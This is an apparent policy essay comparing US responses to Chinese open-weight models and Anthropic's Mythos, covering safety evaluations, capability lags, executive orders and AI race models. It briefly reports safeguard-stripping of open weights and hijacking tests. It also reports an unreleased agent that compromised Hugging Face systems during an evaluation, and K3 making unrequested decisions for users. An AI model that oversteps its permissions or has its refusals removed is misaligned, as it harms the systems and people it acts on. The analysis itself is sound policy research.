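### Later evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI went on testing Chinese open-weight models, but its published assessments covered different things each time.

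| Published | Model | Ability | Safeguards | Party narratives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | Behind the best US models | Weak | About four times the US rate |
| December 2025 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking | Modest gain on V3.1 | Not reported | 26% agreement in Chinese, 7% in English |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months behind | Not reported | Not reported |
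| July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Level with a US model 6 months older | Mixed | Not reported |

CAISI used a larger set of political questions to test Kimi K2 Thinking, so the percentages cannot be compared with those from September. It found almost no censorship in Spanish or Arabic.

The political tests then disappeared from the published assessments. In an August 2026 letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House China committee, called this a critical gap. He also asked why CAISI had lost two directors within months, one of them after four days in the job. Another question concerned reports that officials had blocked CAISI from publishing assessments. All his questions about models, including one on cyberattacks, were about Chinese models.

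But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) was more useful on misuse than the September report, because it covered ability, hijacking and refusals separately and explained the limits of each test. GLM-5.2 also did much better than DeepSeek's models. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it, and it refused most openly malicious requests about hacking. A Chinese open-weight model can therefore have fairly strong safeguards, which is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's explanation.

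### Safeguards, capability and state influence

Weak safeguards, dangerous capability and Chinese state influence are different problems, and a test for one provides little evidence about the others. Governments and journalists still often cited these results together as proof that DeepSeek was unsafe.

A model has weak safeguards if it agrees to harmful requests or obeys an attacker's planted instructions. Refusal rates depend heavily on how the tester phrases the request. GLM-5.2 usually refused when the prompt had an obviously criminal purpose, but it never refused in ten tasks that asked it to develop working attacks on software and gave no reason. Security professionals develop such attacks legitimately, so a developer can't simply block every request for them.

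CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 measured how often the model complied and in how much detail, but not whether its answers were accurate. A model that answers every question about pathogens incorrectly has terrible safeguards but may not be much use to a terrorist. The test can therefore show that GLM-5.2 has weaker safeguards than American models, but not that it would help anyone make a weapon.

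At least with hacking, the original R1 was much more willing to help than able to. In CAISI's tests, it solved 17 percent of the exercises in the Cybench benchmark, against 74 percent for GPT-5. V3.1, released seven months after R1, solved 40 percent. Amodei had made much the same judgement about biology in February.

State influence on a chatbot's answers matters to a student who asks about Tiananmen Square, but hardly at all to someone who wants to write malware. It is also easier to fix in an open model than in a closed one. In February 2025, for example, the American search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China.

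When a model's weights are open, users can remove its refusals in much the same way. CAISI warned that people who host GLM-5.2 themselves can circumvent its protections, however robust they are, and described its own results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) estimated in a November report that removing refusals from a newer Z.ai model costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

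A refusal rate is therefore a better guide to casual misuse than to what a skilled criminal could do with an open model. Someone able to modify R1 to stop refusing requests could do the same to gpt-oss, and would then be limited only by each model's capabilities. The person running an agent, however, has every reason to keep its resistance to hijacking, because they are the potential victim.

Open weights also make capabilities harder to contain, because nobody can withdraw a model once it is released. The best anyone can do is prepare for the capabilities of future downloadable models.

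### How far open models trail

The lag between closed and open models is therefore useful to governments. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability, the lag gives a rough estimate of how long defenders have before anyone can download a model with a similar ability.

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in cyberattack capability. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at the time of testing, trailed by four to seven months. The institute measured a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025, the period that began with R1.

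The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding weaknesses in a program or breaking a cipher, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. DeepSeek's V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. In the other test, models had to carry out longer attacks by themselves in simulated networks, and GLM-5.2 matched only Opus 4.5, which was seven months older.

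CAISI estimates lags across a wider range of subjects, with a method borrowed from school testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and gives each a score on the same scale. If a model has ability $\theta$ and a task has difficulty $d$, the model's chance of success is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(d-\theta)/400}}$$

so a 400-point advantage means ten times the odds. In May 2026 CAISI gave V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 Pro should succeed about 7 percent of the time. CAISI then looked for the date when American models had been at V4 Pro's level and arrived at eight months earlier.

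How far V4 Pro lags behind American models depends on the tasks. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, it was only about two months behind. CAISI's estimate is more credible than DeepSeek's because the agency picked its benchmarks in advance and included private ones that developers could not have trained on. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* nevertheless suggested that CAISI might have a political agenda, because the agency's chart showed the American lead growing while an independent index showed it roughly constant. UK AISI found the lag shrinking, but only in cyber tasks and with different models.

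Later results suggest the lag in cyber tasks has stayed short. NIST put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The security company Irregular found that the model completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once and refused none of the tasks. Z.ai had delayed the release by two weeks for more safety tests.

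How much harm this allows is uncertain. Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* argued in July 2026 that Chinese open models could not yet do much damage, that a ban would be impossible to enforce, and that governments should prepare for stronger models. The article predates GLM-5.3, but its advice still makes sense if the British and American estimates are even roughly right.

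### From test results to policy

American officials mainly used the evidence to advise against Chinese products. Lutnick presented CAISI's first evaluation as a reason not to rely on foreign AI. The Homeland Security order against DeepSeek listed harmful output among its grounds, but did not set a standard for other developers' models. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* accused DeepSeek of training R1 on the outputs of American models. The agencies described this as a threat to America's technological leadership.

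The House committees' report of November 2026 contains a much clearer warning about open weights. Its foreword describes models with powerful hacking abilities that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. Yet the committees' main proposed restrictions depend on where a model came from. They want to ban Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contracts and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, as Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reported.

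They also want a national programme to build American open-weight models, with public computing power and lawful access to the leading closed models for training, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. This would reduce dependence on Chinese suppliers and avoid Communist Party censorship. It would not make safeguards harder to remove, and better American models would also be more useful to criminals. The proposal includes shared evaluation facilities, which could reveal dangerous abilities before release if developers had to use them.

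The British institute treated the lag as a problem for cyber defence, regardless of who had built the model. This is an expected response to evidence of risk, but the institute's findings do not bind developers either. The binding rules that apply regardless of a developer's nationality, such as the EU's duties for general-purpose models and California's SB 53, grew out of legislative efforts that began before R1. No Western government is known to have used the tests of R1 to require safety testing of open-weight or frontier models in general.

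## Two later comparisons: Claude Mythos Preview and Kimi K3

If American officials said little about R1's dangers because the model was Chinese, they would have said more about the dangers of an equally striking American model. Two models from 2026 allow a rough test of this under the same administration. In April, the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from general release because of its ability to find software flaws. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model near the frontier.

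### The alarm over Mythos

Anthropic said that Mythos could find and exploit "zero-day" vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. Zero-days are flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about and so haven't patched. The model could also combine several flaws into a more elaborate attack. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing. OpenAI soon made a similar arrangement for GPT-5.5 Cyber, which had comparable abilities, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule*.

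Officials responded to what the model could do. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called financial executives to an urgent meeting about its possible effects on their industry. Federal agencies hurried to get access to Mythos, even though the Pentagon had recently declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", in effect blacklisting it. The White House began drafting guidance to let agencies get around that designation, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*.

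By early May the White House was considering an executive order to give the government a formal role in vetting new models before release. Some officials wanted a formal review, while others wanted the government to see models first but have no power to block them. Either would have been a sharp change for an administration whose vice president had told the Paris summit that the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

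Officials were also planning to have the Pentagon test the security of AI models used by federal, state and local governments. One person familiar with the plan told Axios that it was in the works before Mythos. The Axios article, *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*, noted that many of the ideas under discussion had been in the Biden order that Trump revoked on his first day.

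### The dispute inside the White House

Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying whether future models should go through a process "just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration can keep a medicine off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective. The president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, quickly played down the remark. Hassett later said that nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs".

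Sacks told Fox Business that "the real issue is not what the American labs do," according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting*. He expected Chinese and other models to have advanced hacking abilities within about six months, and he wanted the country to harden its computer systems first. This is a risk signal in that Sacks thought the capability itself was dangerous. But he attributed the danger mainly to foreign models, although the models that had caused the alarm were American.

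Agencies also disagreed about who should do the testing. The Commerce Department announced that CAISI, its testing body, had reached new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Days later, CAISI's staff were told, without explanation, to take it off their website. A technology industry source described to Axios a "tug-of-war" over whether the Commerce Department or the national security side of the government should handle testing. Economic advisers worried about delays to new products, while security officials worried about a major cyberattack.

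The White House planned to have Trump sign the order on 21 May, with technology executives present, but called off the ceremony at the last minute. CSIS (the Center for Strategic and International Studies) attributes this to doubts among the president and his advisers and to opposition from technology executives. Trump signed a nearly identical text on 2 June, as Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The main change reduced the government's maximum period of early access to a model from 90 days to 30.

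### What the June order provides

Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens by crediting American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to overregulate. It then acknowledges that advanced capabilities bring "new national security considerations". The part that concerns developers is section 3, which gave several agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the following procedure:

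1. The agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models qualify.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
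4. The developer and the government together choose which partners get early access, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

Developers can decline to take part, and the section expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model. The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the government could see a model well before the public does. The order sets no deadline for the NSA's director to decide whether a particular model qualifies.

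The procedure measures only cyber capability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. It also depends on developers being willing to talk to the American government before release. The NSA could test a Chinese open-weight model, but probably only after the weights were public.

Other parts of the order apply to attacks using any model, wherever it was built. The Treasury was to form a clearinghouse, with voluntary help from industry, to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. Homeland Security was to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. The attorney general was to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

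CSIS concluded that the supporters of acceleration had prevailed. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let CAISI test their models before public release, so the order mostly extended existing practice to more agencies. But Dean Ball, who had worked on the AI Action Plan in the White House, thought the order created the machinery for a licensing regime and was a significant loss for Sacks's side. He also objected to keeping the details secret. Sacks called the cut to 30 days "a game changer", because companies could now take part without delaying their releases. He understood the order to apply only to large jumps in hacking ability, like Mythos's.

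CSIS is right that the text imposes no duty on any developer. But Ball was worried about how officials would use it, and companies that want government contracts may find a voluntary request hard to refuse. The government's next step gave his worry some support.

### The directive against foreign users

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the White House directed that no foreign national, inside or outside the United States, should use Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In response, Anthropic paused access for everyone. It had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier that month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

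Two days later, more than a hundred technology and security executives, including some from Google, Adobe and Zoom, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the national cyber director. They argued that the ban had "taken the best models away from defenders" with no real risk to justify it. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former Biden official, pointed out that American security teams rely on foreign engineers. A broad ban could therefore slow the people who fix flaws. The suspension seems to have been fairly short, since Taboga lists Fable 5 among K3's competitors a month later.

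The directive is hard to reconcile with the idea that Washington restricts only Chinese AI. The administration had deliberately avoided mandatory rules on releases, yet its order led an American company to withdraw its best models from its own customers. No American measure against DeepSeek affected ordinary American users comparably. But the directive also restricted access by nationality, so it resembled an export control more than a safety rule. It barred a British engineer fixing bugs for an American bank from using the models but left an American criminal's access unchanged, at least until Anthropic paused them.

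The administration's separate conflict with Anthropic makes the episode harder to interpret. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company before Mythos was announced, so hostility to Anthropic may have made officials more willing to act. A legal expert quoted by Bloomberg Government suggested that Anthropic might have thought the government's tests were wrong. If so, the dispute was partly about evidence, and other developers have a reason to hesitate to offer their models for testing.

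### Kimi K3's ability and price

Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1, and can take in a million tokens of text at once. It came third, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on the research company Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge. It came second to Fable 5 in a test of long office projects that require models to produce documents such as spreadsheets and presentations.

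K3 was near the frontier, as R1 had been, but it was not especially cheap. The table gives Taboga's figures, with prices per million tokens. The fourth column shows the cost of running the whole Intelligence Index with each model.

| Model | Input price | Output price | Cost of running the index | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 | 33 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 | 73 |
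| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 | 69 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $3,753 | 58 |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 | 177 |

An output token from K3 cost half as much as one from GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas o1's had cost about 27 times as much as R1's. K3 used about 130 million output tokens to complete the index, roughly twice the median for other models, so running all the tests cost only 29 percent less than with GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, was weaker than K3 but cost less than a third as much to run. Moonshot soon had too few chips to meet demand for K3 and temporarily stopped taking new subscriptions.

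Share prices fell again, but different companies lost the most. Between the close on 15 July and the close on 17 July, the period Taboga measures, the S&P 500 lost 1.5 percent and the Nasdaq 100 lost 3.1 percent. Those losses were almost the same as in January 2025, but Nvidia fell only 4.6 percent. The largest falls were at two Chinese developers. Zhipu AI, the company behind GLM-5.2, fell 35.1 percent and MiniMax fell 17.1 percent. Investors seem to have treated K3 as a new competitor for companies selling similar models, rather than as evidence that AI needed fewer chips.

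The window also included company results, a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran, so Taboga does not attribute the changes to K3. Still, neither the fighting nor the fall in chip shares easily explains the large losses at Zhipu and MiniMax, which fit his interpretation that a company's exposure to K3 depended more on what it sold than on its nationality.

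### Accusations of theft

About a week after the release, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of building K3 with banned chips and copied American work. According to *White House*, Stan's (2026) article for The Next Web, Kratsios wrote on X that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used such chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The United States bars the sale of these chips to Chinese companies. Kratsios also said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable.

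Bessent accused Chinese companies of stealing intellectual property through distillation and said that sanctions and the Entity List were "on the table". Reports followed that the government might crack down on Chinese models themselves. Thorbecke wrote in a Bloomberg Opinion commentary, *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI*, that neither Moonshot nor Nvidia had publicly addressed the chip allegation by the end of July and that it was unclear whether the allegation was accurate.

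There was some earlier evidence of copying. In February, Anthropic had accused Moonshot and two other Chinese developers of extracting Claude's abilities through more than 24,000 accounts in all. Anthropic attributed about 3.4 million of some 16 million exchanges to Moonshot. It said Moonshot's exchanges were aimed at coding, tool use and step-by-step work, where K3 later did best. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data for K3. The accusation concerned older Claude models, so it does not establish that Moonshot copied Fable, which was still new in June.

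Taboga doubts that copying alone can produce a model that is good at long tasks. A copy learns from the situations its teacher encounters. Once it makes a mistake of its own, it is in a situation its teacher never demonstrated. If the chance of departing from the teacher's path is $\varepsilon$ at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one departure in $T$ steps is

$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^T$$

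If a model has a 1 percent chance of making a mistake at each step, its chance of making at least one is about 10 percent over 10 steps and 63 percent over 100. A developer can train a model to recover from its own mistakes, but that takes reinforcement learning, which Moonshot would have had to do itself. Distillation may still have saved Moonshot much work. Stopping distillation would probably slow a capable Chinese developer but not keep it far behind the frontier.

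### The industry's defence of open models

American technology companies objected to the talk of bans. A group of 179 start-ups and founders wrote to Kratsios and Lutnick, asking them not to ban foreign models. In a second letter, dated 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and others defended open weights and distillation, and warned policymakers not to "conflate legitimate model-development techniques with misappropriation". Anthropic signed neither letter.

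Most of the signatories had a financial interest. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models, and Microsoft and Google can charge for hosting a Chinese model as easily as an American one. OpenAI's signature is surprising because the company had earlier asked for bans on Chinese models in allied countries and complained about distillation. It may have signed because it had returned to releasing open-weight models, or because it feared that a broad rule against distillation would prohibit common practices in its own business.

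Thorbecke argued that a ban would do little for security, because attackers elsewhere could still download the models. She also described how, that month, an unreleased OpenAI agent compromised systems at Hugging Face during an evaluation. Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in its response. One incident isn't enough to tell whether open models help defenders more than attackers, but it fits poorly with a policy that treats Chinese models as the main threat.

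Semafor reported that analysts saw K3 as a sign that the American lead was shrinking and that chip controls had limits. It also cited a Bloomberg columnist who called China's progress a possible "gift" to American AI companies because it strengthened their case against regulation. Companies had used R1 to make much the same case eighteen months earlier.

### Whether officials thought K3 was dangerous

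Kratsios and Bessent complained about how Moonshot had made K3. In the statements reported at the time, neither described what someone could do with the model, and no senior official seems to have called its capability dangerous in itself. Sacks had come closer in May, two months before K3, with his forecast about Chinese hacking tools. That forecast implied that officials should test K3's hacking ability as soon as the model appeared, whether or not Moonshot had broken any rules.

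Moonshot acknowledged that K3 can be too proactive when instructions are ambiguous and make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf. This can cause trouble when a model controls software, but the warning is far milder than Anthropic's about Mythos, and Moonshot still released K3.

By November the concern was mostly about dependence. The Treasury and Kratsios's office had discussed requiring American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report of 18 November in The Straits Times. The aim was to discourage the use of Chinese models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule.

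Chinese models were widely used by then. The three most popular models on OpenRouter in October were all Chinese. Cursor, an American coding tool, had built one of its models on a version of Kimi, and a US government website had used a model from Alibaba. The rental company Airbnb used Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. Airbnb told Reuters that it ran mostly on American models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. It said it used its few Chinese models only through American providers, which kept the data separate.

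Airbnb's reply shows why the proposal is weak as a safety measure. A customer who read the notice would learn where the model came from, but not whether it resisted hijacking or where the company sent the customer's data. A company using an American model with worse safeguards would have nothing to disclose. The proposal makes more sense as a response to dependence, since publicity might persuade some companies to switch suppliers.

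### What three cases can and cannot separate

The table sets the American response to the three models side by side.

| | DeepSeek R1 | Claude Mythos Preview | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | January 2025 | April 2026 | July 2026 |
| Origin | China | United States | China |
| Kind of advance | Cheap reasoning | Finding and exploiting software flaws | General ability near the frontier |
| Access | Open weights | Selected partners | Open weights |
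| Who announced a danger | Outside testers and a rival developer | Its own developer | Moonshot, but only a minor fault |
| What the government did | Called for faster American development, banned the app on many official devices, later excluded DeepSeek from civilian agencies | Created a classified test and voluntary early access, then barred foreigners from successor models | Accused Moonshot of theft, threatened sanctions, discussed disclosure |
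| Whom it constrained | Government staff and contractors | Anthropic and its users | Nobody directly |

The last entry for K3 needs a qualification because the November 2026 chip rule restricts the kind of overseas computing that Kratsios accused Moonshot of using. Officials did not present the rule as a response to K3.

The table is consistent with the view that officials see an American advance as a risk and a Chinese one as competition, but it does not establish that view. Mythos differs from both R1 and K3 in four ways. It is American, it was closed, it represented a leap in offensive hacking, and its own developer raised the alarm. Any one of these differences, or some combination, could explain why governments responded differently, and more detail about the three cases would not settle which.

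The government also had more influence over Anthropic than over Moonshot, because it could negotiate with an American company over a model that few people had. It could not summon Moonshot or recall K3's weights. Timing also mattered. R1 appeared in Trump's first week in office, when his advisers were busy repealing Biden's rules. By the time K3 appeared, Mythos had already frightened officials, the June order was in place, and the White House was trying to preserve a trade truce with China.

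Two OpenAI releases from August 2025 offer a little more evidence. GPT-5 was American and near the frontier, but officials did not propose a drug-style approval process for it, so those two traits were not enough to cause alarm. The open-weight gpt-oss is a better match for the Chinese models. It was American, open and without a dramatic new danger, although it was further from the frontier than K3, and the US government had just called for more such models. That comparison suggests that origin explains the hostility towards DeepSeek and Moonshot but not the silence about capability, since gpt-oss did not alarm officials either.

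The comparison lacks a Chinese model with strong hacking abilities, which would be the most useful case to add. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 comes closest. In their November 2026 report, the House committees warned about downloadable hacking tools, but the main restrictions they proposed still depended on where a model came from. Officials may therefore see a danger because of what a model can do, but decide whom to restrict based on its origin. One congressional report is weak evidence for this, and legislators may behave differently from the White House.

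### The dialogue with China

After a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries, named using Trump's preferred term for AI, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

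An incident channel could be useful whichever country's model caused the incident. For example, if an AI agent attacked a foreign network without anyone ordering it to, its government could use the channel to explain this before the other side retaliated. The channel does not limit what developers can build or release.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xinhua's account mentions no new agreement on AI and no session of the dialogue. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported that Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed to always involve humans in military decisions made with AI and not to let AI act autonomously in major military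 actions. Such an agreement would go further than the one of November 2024, in which Xi and President Biden said that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But the report rests on Bessent's description, and neither side is known to have published a text.

The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. "Problem is, it may be too super," he said of the technology, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). This was a much clearer statement of risk than anything he had said about R1, and he did not blame the danger on China. He did not say what the guardrails would require or when the two countries would negotiate them. At the summit in Shenzhen he had also opposed global regulation that could stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety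 Coordination* (2026). A bilateral deal would fit that position, but only if the two governments can agree on limits for their own developers while still arguing about chips. The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

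## Why a rival's advance might reduce caution, and other explanations

News of a rival's model can make a government more cautious or less cautious. The government may conclude that AI is more dangerous than it had thought, which is a reason to slow down. It may also conclude that its lead is smaller than it had thought, so each month spent on testing uses up a larger share of that lead. R1 gave grounds for both conclusions, but researchers have mostly modelled the second.

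### A model of an AI race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$.

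A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is the enmity between the teams. At $e = 0$ a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at $e = 1$ it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the second team can let it win and expect $s(1 - e)$. Or it can overtake by cutting its own safety to just under $s - \Delta$, which gives it an expected value of about $s - \Delta$. The two options are equally good when

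$$s - \Delta = s(1 - e), \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

with a maximum of 1. If the leader took more precautions than this, the second team would gain by cutting corners to overtake it.

At an enmity of 0.5, a leader that is 0.4 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20 percent. If the lead falls to 0.1, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent, even though the teams' goals have not changed and the technology is no more dangerous at any given safety level. The example illustrates how news of a smaller lead could reduce caution, but it is not a forecast, because nobody knows how to measure enmity or a lead on these scales.

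Armstrong and colleagues also conclude that information tends to increase the danger. The table applies their formulas to two teams, each equally likely to have any capability between 0 and 1.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 67% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% | 67% |

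DeepSeek's publication of R1 was closest to a move from the second row to the third, because American companies already knew their own strength. At an enmity of 0.5, that move makes a disaster less likely on average, since a leader that learns it is far ahead can be careful without losing its lead. So in this model, R1 was bad for safety only because it showed that the gap was small.

In the model, every team already knows how likely a disaster is at each safety level, so no team can learn about the risk from a rival's AI system. The model also has no government that could impose the same precautions on all domestic teams. The paper mentions other simplifications, including that the model has no uncertainty about capabilities and treats enmity as the same between all teams.

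The formula does allow for one kind of learning, about how bad a disaster would be. Enmity is the loss from a rival's success divided by the loss from a disaster, so it falls if both teams come to believe that a disaster would be worse. To keep safety at 0.8 when the lead shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1, enmity would have to fall from 0.5 to 0.125, which means both teams would have to think a disaster eight times as bad as losing, rather than twice as bad. R1 came with test scores that anyone could compare with o1's, but with little information about how much harm it could do. That may help explain why the news about the lead had more effect.

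### When catching up makes a race safer

Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe reach a partly different result in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. They study two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they have learned to make it safer. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state holds back until it catches up. Catching up then increases the shared risk, as Armstrong and colleagues also find. But if the states are very hostile and the lagging state is fairly close behind, it will cut corners on safety for a chance of winning. Once it catches up, it can compete without doing so, and the shared risk falls.

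This result is awkward for supporters of chip controls, because a control that keeps a hostile rival slightly behind could leave it in the most dangerous position. A control that keeps the rival far behind, or no control, might be safer. But the model is about states deploying technologies such as weapons, so it applies only weakly to a company releasing a chatbot.

Governments also misjudge their rivals. Trager (2024) notes in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* that a competitor that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability and too little in safety. One that learns it is far behind may give up, which lowers the risk. The dispute over DeepSeek's costs therefore mattered for safety as well as share prices, because an official who took $6 million as the full cost of matching OpenAI would have overestimated how fragile the American lead was.

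### What Washington did after Sputnik

The United States overestimated a rival after Sputnik, the event commentators most often compared to R1. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", a phrase the Columbia Journalism Review cites as typical of responses that framed the model as Chinese competition.

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957. The satellite was harmless, but its rocket was a version of a missile designed to deliver a nuclear warhead to the United States. In 1958 the US government set up NASA and the defence research agency now called DARPA. Congress also passed the National Defense Education Act, which funded student loans and better teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. Politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but by 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead.

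In the same year, President Eisenhower also pursued arms control. He proposed reserving outer space for peaceful purposes, and in the autumn of 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons for almost three years. Public fear of radioactive fallout did more than Sputnik to bring about the pause. Still, the period shows that a government can speed up its programmes after a rival's advance and negotiate limits with that rival at the same time.

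In a commentary for RUSI, Huw Roberts argued that R1 was not a Sputnik moment, which he defined as a rival surpassing the United States, because DeepSeek had only come close. He also expected chip shortages to hurt Chinese developers more as export controls took effect. He thought a real Sputnik moment might come from a different kind of AI, since Chinese researchers were exploring several approaches, such as brain-inspired systems, while American companies concentrated on making their models larger.

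In *No, DeepSeek isn’t America’s AI Sputnik moment*, published in The Hill, the economist Sebastien Laye also denies that the United States had fallen behind as it had in 1957. But he calls the response to Sputnik a blueprint and proposes an "Apollo Program for AI", with more data centres, research and energy. Someone can therefore reject the comparison and still recommend the policies that usually come with it.

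Another weakness of the Sputnik comparison is that the Soviet Union kept its rocket design secret, whereas DeepSeek published its model and method. American companies could use both, so R1 threatened American competitiveness less than Sputnik had. Criminals in any country could use them too, which the comparison obscures.

### News coverage of DeepSeek

CJR wrote that much of the media coverage framed DeepSeek in geopolitical terms, and Monash Lens' *DeepSeek’s AI* said that reporters relied heavily on metaphors and analogies. These are informed impressions. Counting how many articles or congressional hearings discussed misuse of R1, and how many discussed competition from China, would provide better evidence.

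*The Many Morals of AI* (2026) examines the implied moral of news stories about AI and finds that North American coverage is more cautionary than coverage elsewhere, which it connects with a general negativity in North American news. American journalists were therefore used to presenting AI as a source of trouble, so a habit of cheerful technology reporting can't explain why so few stories about R1 dealt with misuse. However, a story can also be cautionary by warning that China might win the AI race.

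### Polls on safety and the race with China

Politicians could have been responding to public alarm. In an I&I/TIPP poll of 1,478 adults on 29–31 January 2025, most respondents feared losing the AI lead to China and supported more government investment, according to The Daily BS (2025). However, 40 percent of the 2,076 people surveyed in February for ARI's *National Tracking Poll #2502037* (2025) had heard of ChatGPT but not of DeepSeek. ARI, or Americans for Responsible Innovation, supports AI regulation.

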